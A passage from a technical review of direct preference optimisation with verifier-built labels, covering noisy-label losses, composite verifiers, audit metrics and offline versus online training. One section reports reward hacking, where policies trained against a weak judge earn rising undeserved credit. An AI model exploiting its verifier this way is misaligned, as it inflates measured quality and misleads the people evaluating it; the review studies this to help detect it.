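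They also prove that, as the dataset grows, the method finds the right preference direction and nearly all the flipped labels, even if a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof assumes that the model's margins are linear in a fixed set of features, that rewards grow more clear-cut as data accumulate, and that the first DPO fit points in roughly the right direction. They state that the theorem doesn't cover their language-model settings.

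The language-model test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained for two passes on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with some of the labels flipped at random. A reward model compared its outputs with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. The table gives win rates, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
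| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

PLC-DPO also uses margins. It estimates whether each pair is clean, flipped or tied, and mixes the corresponding losses.

### A wrong label or a hard example?

When the policy disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong or the policy may not yet have learned the solution. Neither RW-DPO nor PORT can distinguish these cases from a single pair.

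In the language-model runs, RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the pairs with flipped labels and 11–13% of the clean ones. At a 10% flip rate, three-quarters of the flagged pairs had correct labels, and at 30% half of them did. In simulations with a linear model, where the flips affected only clear-cut comparisons, 91% of the flagged pairs had flipped labels.

The high win rates probably don't come mainly from finding bad labels. RW-DPO beat ordinary DPO even when no labels were flipped. PLC-DPO did equally well, although Luo and colleagues estimate that its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Both methods also ordered fewer clean test pairs correctly than DPO did. With 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO ordered 61.2% correctly and DPO 65.3%.

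Random flips are also less harmful than verifier errors. Luo and colleagues give an example in which a minority of flips follow a pattern. The first DPO fit shifts towards that pattern, and RW-DPO then stays near it. An answer matcher that always rejects a certain format produces this kind of error. Luo and colleagues did not test verifier labels or reasoning tasks.

With a verifier, a developer can make better use of the flags by sending the contradicted pairs to a second check, such as comparing the answers numerically. Pairs that pass keep their full weight.

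### Other noise-robust losses

Conservative DPO uses the soft label described earlier. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, corrects the loss for a known flip rate $\varepsilon$. With $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$, the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaging this over correct and flipped labels gives exactly $\ell(m)$, the loss on clean labels. Conservative and robust DPO change the gradient in opposite ways. Leaving out $\beta$, the gradient factor is $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$ for conservative DPO and $\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for robust DPO. The table compares both methods at $\varepsilon=0.1$ with the reliability model at a fixed $\omega=0.9$.

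| Loss | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Robust DPO | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Reliability of 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Only the reliability model greatly reduces the gradient weight of a pair whose label the policy contradicts. Robust DPO adds a constant to every pair's gradient weight throughout training, which could worsen likelihood displacement in a long run. It may have helped in the short runs of Luo and colleagues for an unrelated reason. Ordinary DPO was still improving between the first and second passes, so stronger updates were useful and weaker ones harmful.

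*CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that both conservative and robust DPO slowed the decline. The strongest existing method in its tests was Dr. DPO, which trains against a worst-case reweighting of the data. The ranking of these losses evidently depends on the data and the measure.

Other methods let the correction vary between pairs. ROPO, as *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes it, suppresses gradients from uncertain pairs and alternates training with filtering. FA-DPO, from *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), models a flip probability that depends on the example. This suits verifiers better than a global rate, since a developer could predict errors from the solve rate or the answer's format. But most of these methods are built to correct flips, and the earlier table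 suggests that hidden ties, which are best given no weight, are more common.

### Verifiers that combine several criteria

A composite verifier can produce poor preference pairs even when it is accurate on every criterion. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to design engine parts that must be feasible to make and close to a target mass. Their verifier uses one learned score for feasibility and another for closeness to the target. They ranked 16 samples for each of 1,000 requirements and paired the top four with the bottom four, giving 4,000 pairs.

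One ranking added the two scores. The other used a hard gate, which put every design that looked feasible above every design that didn't and ranked by mass within each group. An exact program then evaluated the trained models' designs.

| Ranking rule | Feasibility gap in pairs | Mass gap in pairs | Success per draw | Success choosing from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.134 | 0.596 |
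| Hard gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.311 | 0.758 |
| Sum, feasibility × 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.258 | 0.571 |
| Sum, feasibility × 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.312 | 0.770 |

The simple sum did worse because the feasibility score varies much more than the mass score and so determines the ranking. The resulting pairs train the model to make feasible designs but contain little information about mass.

The third row used the weight that best selected a single design from 16 on validation data, but its pairs were worse than the gate's. Selecting one design only requires the top of the ranking to be right, while building a pair also requires the bottom to be right. Suppose design A is feasible with the right mass, B is feasible with the wrong mass, and C is infeasible with the right mass. A design scores 4 if it is feasible and −4 if it isn't, and its mass scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

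| Feasibility weight | A | B | C | Pair of best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | −3 | A over C |
| 0.005 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | A over B |

Both rules select A. The first pair contrasts only feasibility and the second only mass, so DPO would learn different things from them.

The weight of 0.1 matched the gate even though the two sets shared only 15% of their pairs. Cieślak and Łubiński had chosen it in advance because its pairs had contrasts similar to the gate's. A related rule then failed a preregistered test on programs for processing heart recordings, where it didn't match the gate for any of three model families. On GSM8K, where the goal was a correct answer in a box, the sum and the gate built nearly the same pairs, and the trained models succeeded about equally often (64.7% and 64.2%). Checking the gap on each criterion before training takes little compute, but good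 average gaps don't guarantee a good policy.

In *LoV3D*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found much less sensitivity to component weights. Their model reads brain scans and writes a structured report, and the verifier scores the report's anatomy labels, diagnosis, account of change over time, reasoning and summary. For each scan, they pair the highest- and lowest-scoring of four candidate reports. When they rebuilt the pairs under four other weightings, 91–97% stayed the same.

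They attribute this to the scoring, which mostly treats each label as either right or wrong, so a report with more errors loses under any reasonable weights. The alternative weightings were also moderate, such as equal weights or extra weight on diagnosis, whereas the engine experiment varied a weight by a factor of 200. Pairs that keep the same order under every weighting can still be wrong, because every weighting used the same reference labels. Jiang and colleagues address part of that problem by giving partial credit near the boundary between two labels, where a tiny difference in measured volume would otherwise turn a right label into a wrong one.

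### An audit that gets worse as the policy improves

Developers who retrain a policy in rounds need to know whether each component of the verifier still works. Cieślak and Łubiński show that a natural test, measuring AUC on fresh outputs, can mislead. AUC is how often a full success scores higher than a failure.

Suppose success requires both a correct answer and the right format, and we are testing the format checker. Let $q$ be the share of failures whose format is right. Then

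$$\text{AUC}=(1-q)\,A_{\text{own}}+q\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ compares successes with format failures and $A_{\text{cross}}$ compares them with failures that have the right format. A perfect format checker has $A_{\text{own}}=1$. It cannot separate the second group, so $A_{\text{cross}}=\tfrac12$ and the AUC is $1-q/2$. As the policy masters the format, $q$ approaches 1 and the perfect checker's AUC falls to that of a coin toss.

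On GSM8K, DPO raised $q$ from 0.16 to 0.96. The format checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, while $A_{\text{own}}$ stayed above 0.99. The checker was as good as before but had almost no format failures left to catch.

Retraining a checker in response to the low score can make it worse. In the heart-recording task, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained a checker of hardware limits on fresh outputs, using overall success as the label. Its AUC for the hardware limits, measured on the original policy's outputs, fell by between 0.09 and 0.48. Using the correct component labels avoided most of the loss, but in one of four settings the AUC still fell by 0.24, because the fresh outputs contained too few violations to learn from. Adding an equal number of old outputs restored it to 1.00. These checkers were small classifiers. The AUC formula also applies to large judge models, but nobody has yet shown the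 same damage in one.

### Safeguards against saying less

A verifier that counts errors can reward a response for saying less. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, faced this problem with summaries of hospital stays. Their method, VERI-DPO, splits each summary into claims and has a verifier compare every claim with the patient's records. The verifier is weak on single claims. Its confident contradiction flags were right only 29% of the time and caught 18% of the contradictions.

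VERI-DPO therefore compares totals over whole summaries. A supported claim earns 1 point, a contradicted one costs 3 and one that the records don't address costs 0.5. Summaries also earn a little for each claim up to twelve and lose points for repetition and boilerplate. From eight candidates, the method keeps a pair only if

- the scores differ by at least 2 points,
- the numbers of claims differ by at most six,
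- the chosen summary has at most one confident flag and two predicted contradictions, and
- the rejected summary has at least one confident flag.

As a further safeguard, a checkpoint qualifies for selection only if its summaries, on average, are at least 95% of the original length and lose no more than half a claim, and at least 80% of them pass a quality check.

The trained model's rate of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% according to the verifier that built the pairs, but only from 11.6% to 6.4% according to GPT-4o. Some of the improvement measured with the first verifier is therefore probably specific to that verifier. The summaries also grew longer. Two researchers who didn't know which model wrote which summary preferred the trained model's for accuracy in 56 of 100 assessments and the original model's in 18. On 1,000 patients from a later dataset, the rate measured with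 GPT-4o fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%.

To test the safeguards, the researchers built pairs without the controls on coverage and repetition. The verifier measured a larger difference between the two summaries in these pairs, but the chosen summaries now had 1.6 fewer claims on average. Training on these pairs produced five times as much repetition and fewer supported claims. GPT-4o measured a contradiction rate of 8.6% without the controls and 7.4% with them. The training verifier detected little of this decline in quality, measuring 1.6% without the controls and 1.3% with them.

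### Do policies learn to exploit the verifier?

The clearest documented cases come from online reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which agreed with the reference panel on 76–82% of judgements. The rate of undeserved credit began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, for policies of three sizes. The reference panel's score for the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then declined, whereas a policy trained against the stronger GPT-OSS-120B kept improving until the end of training.

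Offline DPO gives a policy less opportunity to exploit the verifier, because the verifier never scores anything the policy writes after training begins. It can still reinforce any trick already present in the chosen responses. Iterative DPO brings back the opportunity, since a trick that becomes more common in one round can win more pairs in the next. VERI-DPO's gap between the two judges is consistent with some exploitation, but it could also arise because the policy improved most on the errors that its verifier detects best.

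*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) distinguishes cases where true correctness rises despite more verifier errors from reward hacking in the strict sense, where true correctness falls as acceptance rises. Suppose acceptance rises from 40% to 60% while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 25%. True correctness still rises, from 36% to 45%. If the wrong share had risen to 45%, true correctness would have fallen to 33%, which would be reward hacking. By GPT-4o's verdicts, VERI-DPO is an example of the first case.

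*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring a policy's outputs with both the verifier used in training and a panel of verifiers not used in training. A real improvement should raise both scores. However, as with TUR-DPO's checks, this comparison would miss an error that all the verifiers share.

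## How does DPO compare with reinforcement learning on the same verifier?

Switching from DPO to GRPO or PPO usually changes both the loss and the source of the training responses. Most developers run DPO on a fixed set of pairs, while GRPO and PPO draw new responses from the policy throughout training. In the best-controlled comparison, which used the same model, problems and verifier for every method, drawing new responses mattered much more than the choice of loss.

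### Changing the loss and the sampling separately

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems with stored answers. An open-source answer matcher checked the model's answers. For DPO, they used the standard recipe, with one random pair per problem.

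Lanchantin and colleagues generated responses with a separate copy of the model, the generator, and varied how often they updated it to match the policy. Offline DPO never updates the generator, while online DPO updates it after every training step. Two intermediate versions, which they call semi-online, update it every 10 steps and every 100 steps, respectively.

| Method | Steps between generator updates | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
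|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | never updated | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Online DPO scored 5.0 points more than offline DPO on MATH-500, but only 0.6 more than GRPO. On the NuminaMath test set, which has 1,980 problems and so gives the most precise scores, the differences were 3.2 and 0.8 points. Updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step.

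Other changes to the loss made little difference either. Lanchantin and colleagues tried averaging the DPO loss over every accepted–rejected pair for a problem, and adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. They also tried an NLL term, which is meant to keep the probability of the chosen solutions from falling. It didn't help, but that probability hardly fell in their runs anyway.

The paper gives standard errors over "50 random seeds", which are 50 sampled answers to each test problem, not 50 training runs. These standard errors therefore don't measure how much the scores would vary between training runs, and the small differences between online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO may be noise. The result is also specific to a form of GRPO that uses only fresh responses and leaves out the usual division by response length.

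Some of the 5-point gain from online sampling may come from the reference policy. The researchers kept the reference fixed in some settings and updated it with the generator in others. When they kept it fixed in online training, responses became much shorter and the validation reward fell. Offline DPO updates neither the generator nor the reference, so comparing it with online DPO can mix the effect of fresh responses with the effect of an updated reference. The same problem affected the iterative experiments of Pang and colleagues.

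A looser comparison also found no large advantage for reinforcement learning. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) compared models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base. Iterative DPO with the paper's method for reusing data averaged 47.8% on mathematics. Another DPO model, DPO-VP, averaged 46.9%, and Simple-RL-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, 45.7%. These models come from separate projects with their own settings, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence about the methods.

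### Why PPO won on code in 2024

In an earlier study, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a large advantage for reinforcement learning. They trained Code Llama models on APPS, a set of programming problems with unit tests. The table shows the percentage of problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts.

| Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
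|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO, baseline settings | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| PPO, improved settings | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Iterative DPO made the model slightly worse, while PPO with improved settings more than doubled its score on competition problems. On the harder CodeContests dataset, the fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, and iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%. The model trained with offline DPO, on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none of the problems and often wrote meaningless code.

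The two PPO rows show how much such comparisons depend on tuning. With the baseline settings, PPO scored 16 points below iterative DPO on introductory problems. It improved with advantage normalisation, larger batches and a reference model that slowly followed the policy. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, didn't benefit from PPO even with the improved settings.

DPO and PPO also learned from different programs. For iterative DPO on APPS, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs per problem and, if all five failed, used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. This must have happened often on hard problems, so many chosen programs were probably ones the model would rarely write. PPO learned only from the model's own programs. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems with no accepted response, and their DPO runs matched GRPO. Repeating the code experiment with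 that rule would show how much of DPO's failure came from the dataset solutions.

### Explanations for the gain from fresh responses

The simplest explanation is that a fixed dataset covers only the mistakes sampled before training. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time, makes mistake A 50% of the time and mistake B 10%. If we sample the rejected responses before training, only one in six contains B. Training may suppress A and leave B as the main mistake, but five in six pairs would still target A. With online sampling, nearly every new rejected response would contain B.

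DPO can also make the policy more likely to give responses that appear in none of the pairs. Xu and colleagues showed this on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses. One response was missing from the data and wasn't the best, but DPO raised its probability from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO would sample such a response during training and apply both the reward and the KL penalty to it.

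Staleness is a closely related explanation. A model's own samples represent its mistakes well at the start of training, but less well as the model changes. Data from another model may never represent them. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no visible harm from a lag of up to 100 steps, so responses don't have to come from the latest policy to be useful.

Preference labels discard the size of the reward, but this can't explain much of the gap between offline and online training. With a pass-or-fail verifier and one pair per problem, the labels discard the solve rate, which GRPO uses to weight problems. Online DPO also discards the solve rate, and it still matched GRPO. Discarding the size of the reward could matter more with graded verifiers.

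In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) consider why online training helps when people supply the preferences. In theory it shouldn't, because a reward model can only lose information from the preference data and sampling from the policy can't add any. They find most support for the explanation that checking a response is often simpler than writing one, so the data can be enough to learn a good verifier even if they aren't enough to learn a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then uses that verifier to narrow the search to policies that are optimal for relatively simple verifiers.

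This argument fits learned judges better than answer checkers. A checker's stored answers are not in the preference pairs, so each verdict on a new response adds information that the original pairs lacked. Online training with an answer checker can therefore help even without the mechanism Swamy and colleagues propose.

One experiment that would help separate these explanations is to run online DPO, save all its pairs, and then train a second copy of the starting model on the same pairs in random order. Both runs would need to reset the reference at the same steps. They would cover the same mistakes, but in the second run the pairs would no longer match the policy's current behaviour. Coverage would be the better explanation if the second run did as well as the first, and staleness would be if it did only as well as offline DPO.

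The other would test Swamy and colleagues' argument about checking and writing. A developer could train a judge only on the offline pairs and use it to label fresh responses. The judge would add no information beyond those pairs, so an improvement over offline DPO would support the argument.

### Using verifier rewards on old responses

Reinforcement learning can also use old responses, but it has to account for the policy that wrote them. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each response's contribution by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Small differences between the policies compound over long responses. If the current policy makes every token 1% more likely, the ratio for a response of 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. Developers can cap the ratio or apply it to tokens separately, but both introduce bias.

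Several newer methods avoid these ratios by using a property of the optimal policy from DPO's derivation: the reward minus the implicit reward is the same for every response to a prompt, whoever wrote it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, turn it into a loss for a group of $n$ responses:

$$\mathcal L=\beta\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{R_i/\beta}\right)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}R_i,\qquad R_i=r_i-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

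The loss is zero if all the $R_i$ are equal and positive otherwise. To compare it with DPO, take one accepted and one rejected response with margin $m$. Their adjusted rewards differ by $1-m$, and the loss becomes

$$\beta\log\cosh\left(\frac{1-m}{2\beta}\right).$$

It is lowest at $m=1$, the optimum for a 0/1 reward, whereas DPO keeps widening the margin. AGRO, an earlier method, instead minimises the variance of the $R_i$. For the same pair, that variance is $(1-m)^2/4$, which is, up to a constant factor, IPO's squared loss with a target of 1 instead of ½.

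In practice, the policy is far from the loss's final target. Zhang and Zhang use $\beta=0.01$, so a margin of 1 requires the log-ratio between the two responses to change by 100. They also reset the reference to the current policy every 160 updates, which returns every margin to zero. How the loss weights responses during training therefore probably matters more than its final target.

Suppose a share $p$ of a group's responses pass. Immediately after a reset, and with $\beta$ this small, the accepted responses share a total weight of 1 and the rejected ones have almost none. The gradient step subtracts the average score of the whole group from that of the accepted responses:

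$$\bar s^+-\big[p\,\bar s^++(1-p)\,\bar s^-\big]=(1-p)\,(\bar s^+-\bar s^-).$$

The ordinary policy gradient has a factor of $p(1-p)$. Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization (GGPO) approximately follows the gradient of $\log p$, which has a factor of $1-p$ instead, so a problem with one accepted response out of eight has seven times the influence of a problem with seven accepted. GRPO gives those two problems equal influence. GGPO therefore also weights problems by difficulty, which could account for some of its advantage over GRPO.

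As training continues, GGPO gives more weight to accepted responses whose probability has grown least since the last reset. This should help preserve different ways of solving a problem. When Zhang and Zhang removed this part of the weighting, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 46.6% to 45.1%, although the 45.1% comes from a single training run.

### How long do fixed data remain useful?

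Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a fixed dataset of responses, all generated by the starting model before training. They kept only groups that contained both accepted and rejected responses. Each method ran for 400 updates, with 32 groups of eight responses per update, and used each response only once. The table shows MATH-500 scores averaged over three training seeds.

| Updates | GRPO | GRPO with capped importance weights | AGRO | GGPO |
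|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| 80 | 37.6 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 54.8 |
| 160 | 38.4 | 57.9 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| 240 | 38.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 | 59.8 |
| 320 | 39.8 | 54.5 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| 400 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 46.4 | 48.3 |

GGPO made more than four-fifths of its total gain in the first 80 updates. Its best score was only 1.5 points above that of GRPO with capped weights, and both methods got much worse after 240 updates. Ordinary GRPO improved slowly and didn't collapse, probably because its clipping blocks updates that would move the policy far from the one that generated the data.

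A likely cause of the decline is that the policy had moved too far from the fixed data. Repeated training on the same responses can't explain it, because no method trained on any response twice. GGPO may also allow a problem like likelihood displacement. Its loss depends only on differences between the $R_i$, so all the responses in a group can become less likely together without changing the loss. With fresh sampling, the text that became more likely instead would soon appear in the training data, and the verifier would score it.

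Data that were merely old caused less trouble. In longer runs of 8,000 updates, Zhang and Zhang varied how many updates they made before collecting new responses. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | New responses every 8 updates | New responses every 128 updates |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6 | 39.0 |
| GRPO with capped importance weights | not reported | 40.7 |
| AGRO | 45.1 | 40.9 |
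| GGPO | 46.6 | 46.4 |

GGPO's score hardly changed, which agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' result for DPO with a generator updated every 100 steps. With a suitable loss, a developer can apparently make around a hundred updates between rounds of data collection. That number will depend on the learning rate and batch size, since these determine how far each update moves the policy.

GGPO depends heavily on resetting its reference. With a fixed reference, it averaged 33.0% in the run with frequent collection, compared with 42.6% for GRPO. Its advantage over GRPO was smaller on a 4-billion-parameter model, where it scored 57.0% and GRPO scored 55.5% in one run each.

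We can't tell from these experiments whether GGPO is better than DPO, because they don't include DPO. They also don't measure the full loss in accuracy from using fixed data. GGPO reached 72.4% on MATH-500 with regular data collection, compared with 59.8% at its best on fixed data, but the run with regular collection had 20 times as many updates.

Fresh sampling is also limited, because the policy learns only from solutions it can already find. *MINTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having another model correct the policy's work as the policy writes. On mathematics, the other model reviews each new section of 512 tokens. If it finds an error, it deletes the text from the error onward and writes up to 64 tokens before the policy continues. It does this at most four times per solution, so the policy still writes most of the text.

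To learn from these mixed solutions without importance weights, they minimise

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-(r-\bar r)\right)^2,$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy before the update and $\bar r$ is the average reward of solutions it wrote without help. For text that the other model wrote, they replace $\pi_t$'s log-probability with either that same value or a constant. The target for an accepted solution is never negative, so the loss penalises a large fall in its probability, unlike DPO's or GGPO's. The researchers report improvements of up to 9.4 points over the strongest competing method on mathematics and code. Moderate correction worked best, which suggests that text too unlike the policy's own is harder to learn from.

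### Cost, simplicity and reuse

DPO's clearest advantage is computational efficiency. A training step needs only two responses per problem, while GRPO usually trains on a larger group, so DPO needs less GPU memory. Offline DPO can also generate all its responses in advance, and semi-online DPO can generate them in large parallel batches. However, in Lanchantin and colleagues' training, roughly half the problems in each batch produced no usable pair, so DPO saves less compute on sampling than on training.

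*Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024) compares training times on logical reasoning problems. The DPO methods took less than 16 hours on four H100 GPUs, while PPO and GRPO took more than 40 hours on the same hardware. All the methods improved the model on the task they trained it for, and DPO beat PPO when both used step-level rewards. DPO would save less time if the 16 hours exclude sampling and labelling solutions.

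The iterative DPO run in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* used 8,000 preference pairs and took two days on one A100 GPU. Online DPO is less suited to small budgets because it needs a generator running alongside training. Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 H200 GPUs for their mathematics experiments, including eight for generation.

A fixed set of pairs also lets developers inspect the labels before training, compare several losses on identical data, and rerun an experiment without sampling again. Such comparisons are harder with online training because each change to the method also changes the responses used for training.

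Reinforcement learning can reuse some data too, although DPO remains simpler. In *RLVR without Ineffective Samples*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) keep recent groups of responses that contain both successes and failures. When the new responses to a problem all pass or all fail, they replace that group with a stored one. They use importance weights to correct for the older policy that generated the stored group, but still limit each update relative to the current policy. They report using far fewer samples to reach about the same performance as a leading method that keeps sampling until it has enough mixed groups.

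### Where developers use DPO

Published recipes for reasoning models more often use DPO before RLVR than in place of it. *Tulu 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI, used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR, and the institute's Olmo 3 reasoning models (2025) followed the same order. In both, the DPO pairs came mainly from comparing different models' responses, not from an answer checker, so DPO's general popularity may overstate how common verifier-derived pairs are in these recipes.

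Other developers have trained reasoning models with different losses. DeepSeek used GRPO at large scale for DeepSeek-R1. According to Zhang and Zhang, Kimi k1.5 (2025) used a squared loss based on the same property of the optimal policy that GGPO uses, and its developers updated the reference repeatedly. That method is mathematically closer to IPO than to PPO, though its developers describe it as reinforcement learning. The largest commercial developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to know how many still use DPO.

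Lanchantin and colleagues provide some evidence for putting general preference training before training with a verifier. They used online DPO for both stages and changed only the order. After mathematics training, the model scored 58.7% on MATH-500. Further training on general chat, with a reward model as the judge, lowered this to 33.3%, well below the original model's 47.4%. With chat training first, the final score was 54.7%.

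Training on mathematics last was better for mathematics but worse for chat. The resulting model won 71.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 78.8% for the model that finished with chat training. Training on both tasks at once gave 57.3% on MATH-500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval, so it kept nearly all the improvement in mathematics but gained less on chat than either sequence.
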